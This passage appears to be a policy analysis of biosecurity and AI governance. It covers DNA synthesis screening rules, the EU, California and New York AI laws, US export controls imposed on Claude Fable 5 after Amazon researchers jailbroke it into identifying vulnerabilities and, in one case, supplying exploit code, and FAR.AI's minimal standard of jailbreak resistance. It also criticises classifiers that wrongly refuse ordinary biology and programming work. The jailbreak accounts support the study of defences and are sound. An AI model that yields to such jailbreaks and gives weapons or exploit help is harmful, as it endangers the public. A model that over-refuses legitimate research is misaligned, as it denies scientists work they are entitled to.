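| United States | National policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
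| United Kingdom | Government guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet, but it would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| China and India | No national policy | Nobody, although some large Chinese suppliers have joined an industry screening scheme |

The British guidance asks suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. The EU proposal would have national authorities audit suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. It would also create an advisory group to watch for new biological risks, including those from AI models, according to White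 & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

### Where screening still has gaps

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers with both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that those with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening.

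*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other concerns that scientists raised with the magazine *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace older machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

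American rules also have some influence abroad, because foreign suppliers must meet them to sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and that domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. That reduction would require rules for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers, so its influence will be smaller.

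Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, deal with screening, and the Senate bill would extend it to the private sector. Neither had passed by mid-November, and either will have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027.

Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. Major American DNA manufacturers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, partly because companies that screen orders now compete with companies that don't. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies can easily make this request, since other companies would do the screening and pay for it. They are still right that it would help, because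 screening works even when someone has used a model with no safeguards.

Cost is one objection to wider screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls it a major barrier, but also cites a figure of only £0.95 per gene-length order for checking a customer's legitimacy. A large supplier could probably afford that, but a small one would also have to set up the system and find someone who understands the flagged orders. Mehta and Hopkins therefore worry that mandatory screening could entrench the largest companies, and suggest a competitive market in screening services that small suppliers could buy.

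Gronvall also told *Science* that screening synthetic DNA does not block every way of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. Laboratories face separate rules, including a policy on high-risk life science research that the White House issued in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya as saying that the policy treats some kinds of research as too risky to pursue at all. Rules like these work best on people in recognised institutions, since a lone attacker with a private laboratory would have little reason to follow them.

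### What AI laws require of developers

The EU, California and New York have the main laws on catastrophic misuse of AI models.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets extra duties for developers of the most capable models, which it presumes to include any that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. These developers must test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that do not sign it must still obey the Act. Under the code, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and they should generally use independent testers as well as their own.

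California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one possible cause. Developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far they used outside evaluators. The law does not require outside testing or set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks.

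Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act is similar to California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident.

| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 10 days for a death, 15 days for serious harm to health |
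| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

These reporting rules would probably miss most of the failures that matter for biology. In the EU and California, a reportable incident generally involves harm, so a universal jailbreak for biological weapons would not usually count unless someone had used it to hurt people. Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors for eleven months with no known harm, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report that either. Requiring reports only after harm makes much more sense for car faults, which cause many small accidents before anyone sees a pattern, than for biological weapons, where the first reportable incident could be a pandemic.

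In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The order did not suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only Congress or a court can override a state law.

The federal government has no general testing requirement. In September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens described the American system as voluntary consultation between AI companies and officials. They reported growing calls for the government to review new models, perhaps through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks.

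### The export controls on Fable 5

In June 2026 the government acted against a model without needing such a law. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code for exploiting one. The government responded with export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide.

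The concern was cybersecurity, and the reported jailbreak had nothing to do with biological weapons. Anthropic said the jailbreak did not reveal any hacking ability unique to its Mythos-level models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 19 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure is weak evidence of how well it blocks other techniques. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". However, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

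The government could use the same power after a biological jailbreak. Such a jailbreak might be a stronger reason for controls, since defences against a pathogen take much longer to prepare than a software fix. A developer now has to consider that one serious report could lead to its best model being taken off the market, a much larger penalty than the fines in the state laws.

It is a poor precedent in other ways. Developers had no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes. If any successful jailbreak were enough, the government could suspend every leading model, because the UK's AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested. The threat of suspension also gives developers a reason to conceal failures, and may make outside researchers hesitate to report them. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google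 and others on a common way to rate and respond to jailbreaks, which could make government decisions more predictable if officials adopted it.

A rushed repair could also do more harm in biology. Programmers whose harmless requests trigger the new classifier get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Biologists already lose access to the strongest models for much of their work, and a developer trying to lift a suspension would have a strong incentive to block more of it. Before lifting the controls entirely, the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. In a biological case, the equivalent would be restoring access first for vaccine developers and public health agencies.

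### A minimum standard for safeguards

Export controls on one model do nothing about the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several more, so the security of all of them depends heavily on the weakest. Suppose an attacker tries m models, and model i gives the necessary help with probability pᵢ. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one model helps is

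1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

If three models each help with a harmful request 1% of the time and a fourth helps 80% of the time, an attacker who tries all four has about an 81% chance of getting help, assuming their responses are independent. Making the first three refuse every time would lower that chance only to 80%, while reducing the fourth model's rate to 1% would lower it to about 4%.

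The calculation assumes that all four models are equally capable, which is often untrue. A model with poor safeguards does little damage if it has little knowledge of biology, so the model that matters is the one with the weakest safeguards among those that could give substantial help. The attacker also risks detection with each model they try, although no single company would see all the attempts.

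Some evidence supports the argument. After Anthropic banned the covert platform for life scientists, its developer routed sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. FAR.AI also found that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four models it tested.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that every frontier model should be able to withstand. The first version consists of popular jailbreak techniques and methods for combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a company cannot say that the standard is impossible to meet. A model that fails lacks protection its competitors already have, though passing does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models need more testing, and refer to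 it in international agreements.

This is a sensible starting point, and more useful than a law that only requires each company to follow its own plan. But making it compulsory raises several objections.

Cost is probably the weakest of these objections for large companies. Anthropic has cut the extra computation its classifiers need to a small fraction of the original amount, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford to screen its answers. A smaller company that adapts someone else's model may struggle more. A standard based on what the leading developers already do could also protect them from competition, much as screening rules could favour large DNA suppliers.

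FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks, much as other testers keep their questions secret. This is reasonable, but a company that fails the test, or a scientist who thinks it is unfair, cannot fully check the result. A government body such as CAISI could hold the secret part of the test and hear appeals. NIST will have a similar role in DNA screening, where it will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software.

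The most serious objection is that regulation could hinder research. If regulators measured only resistance to attacks, developers could pass by refusing nearly every question about biology, and more scientists would move to models with no safeguards. The obvious remedy is to limit both the attack success rate and the rate at which models wrongly refuse questions from working biologists. Regulators would have to decide how much delay to legitimate research is acceptable, and biologists should have a say.

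A minimum standard would also leave out some of the models an attacker might choose. A purchasing rule, like the American policy on DNA, affects only companies that want the government's money. No standard for a company's own service can protect an open-weight model after someone has downloaded it.
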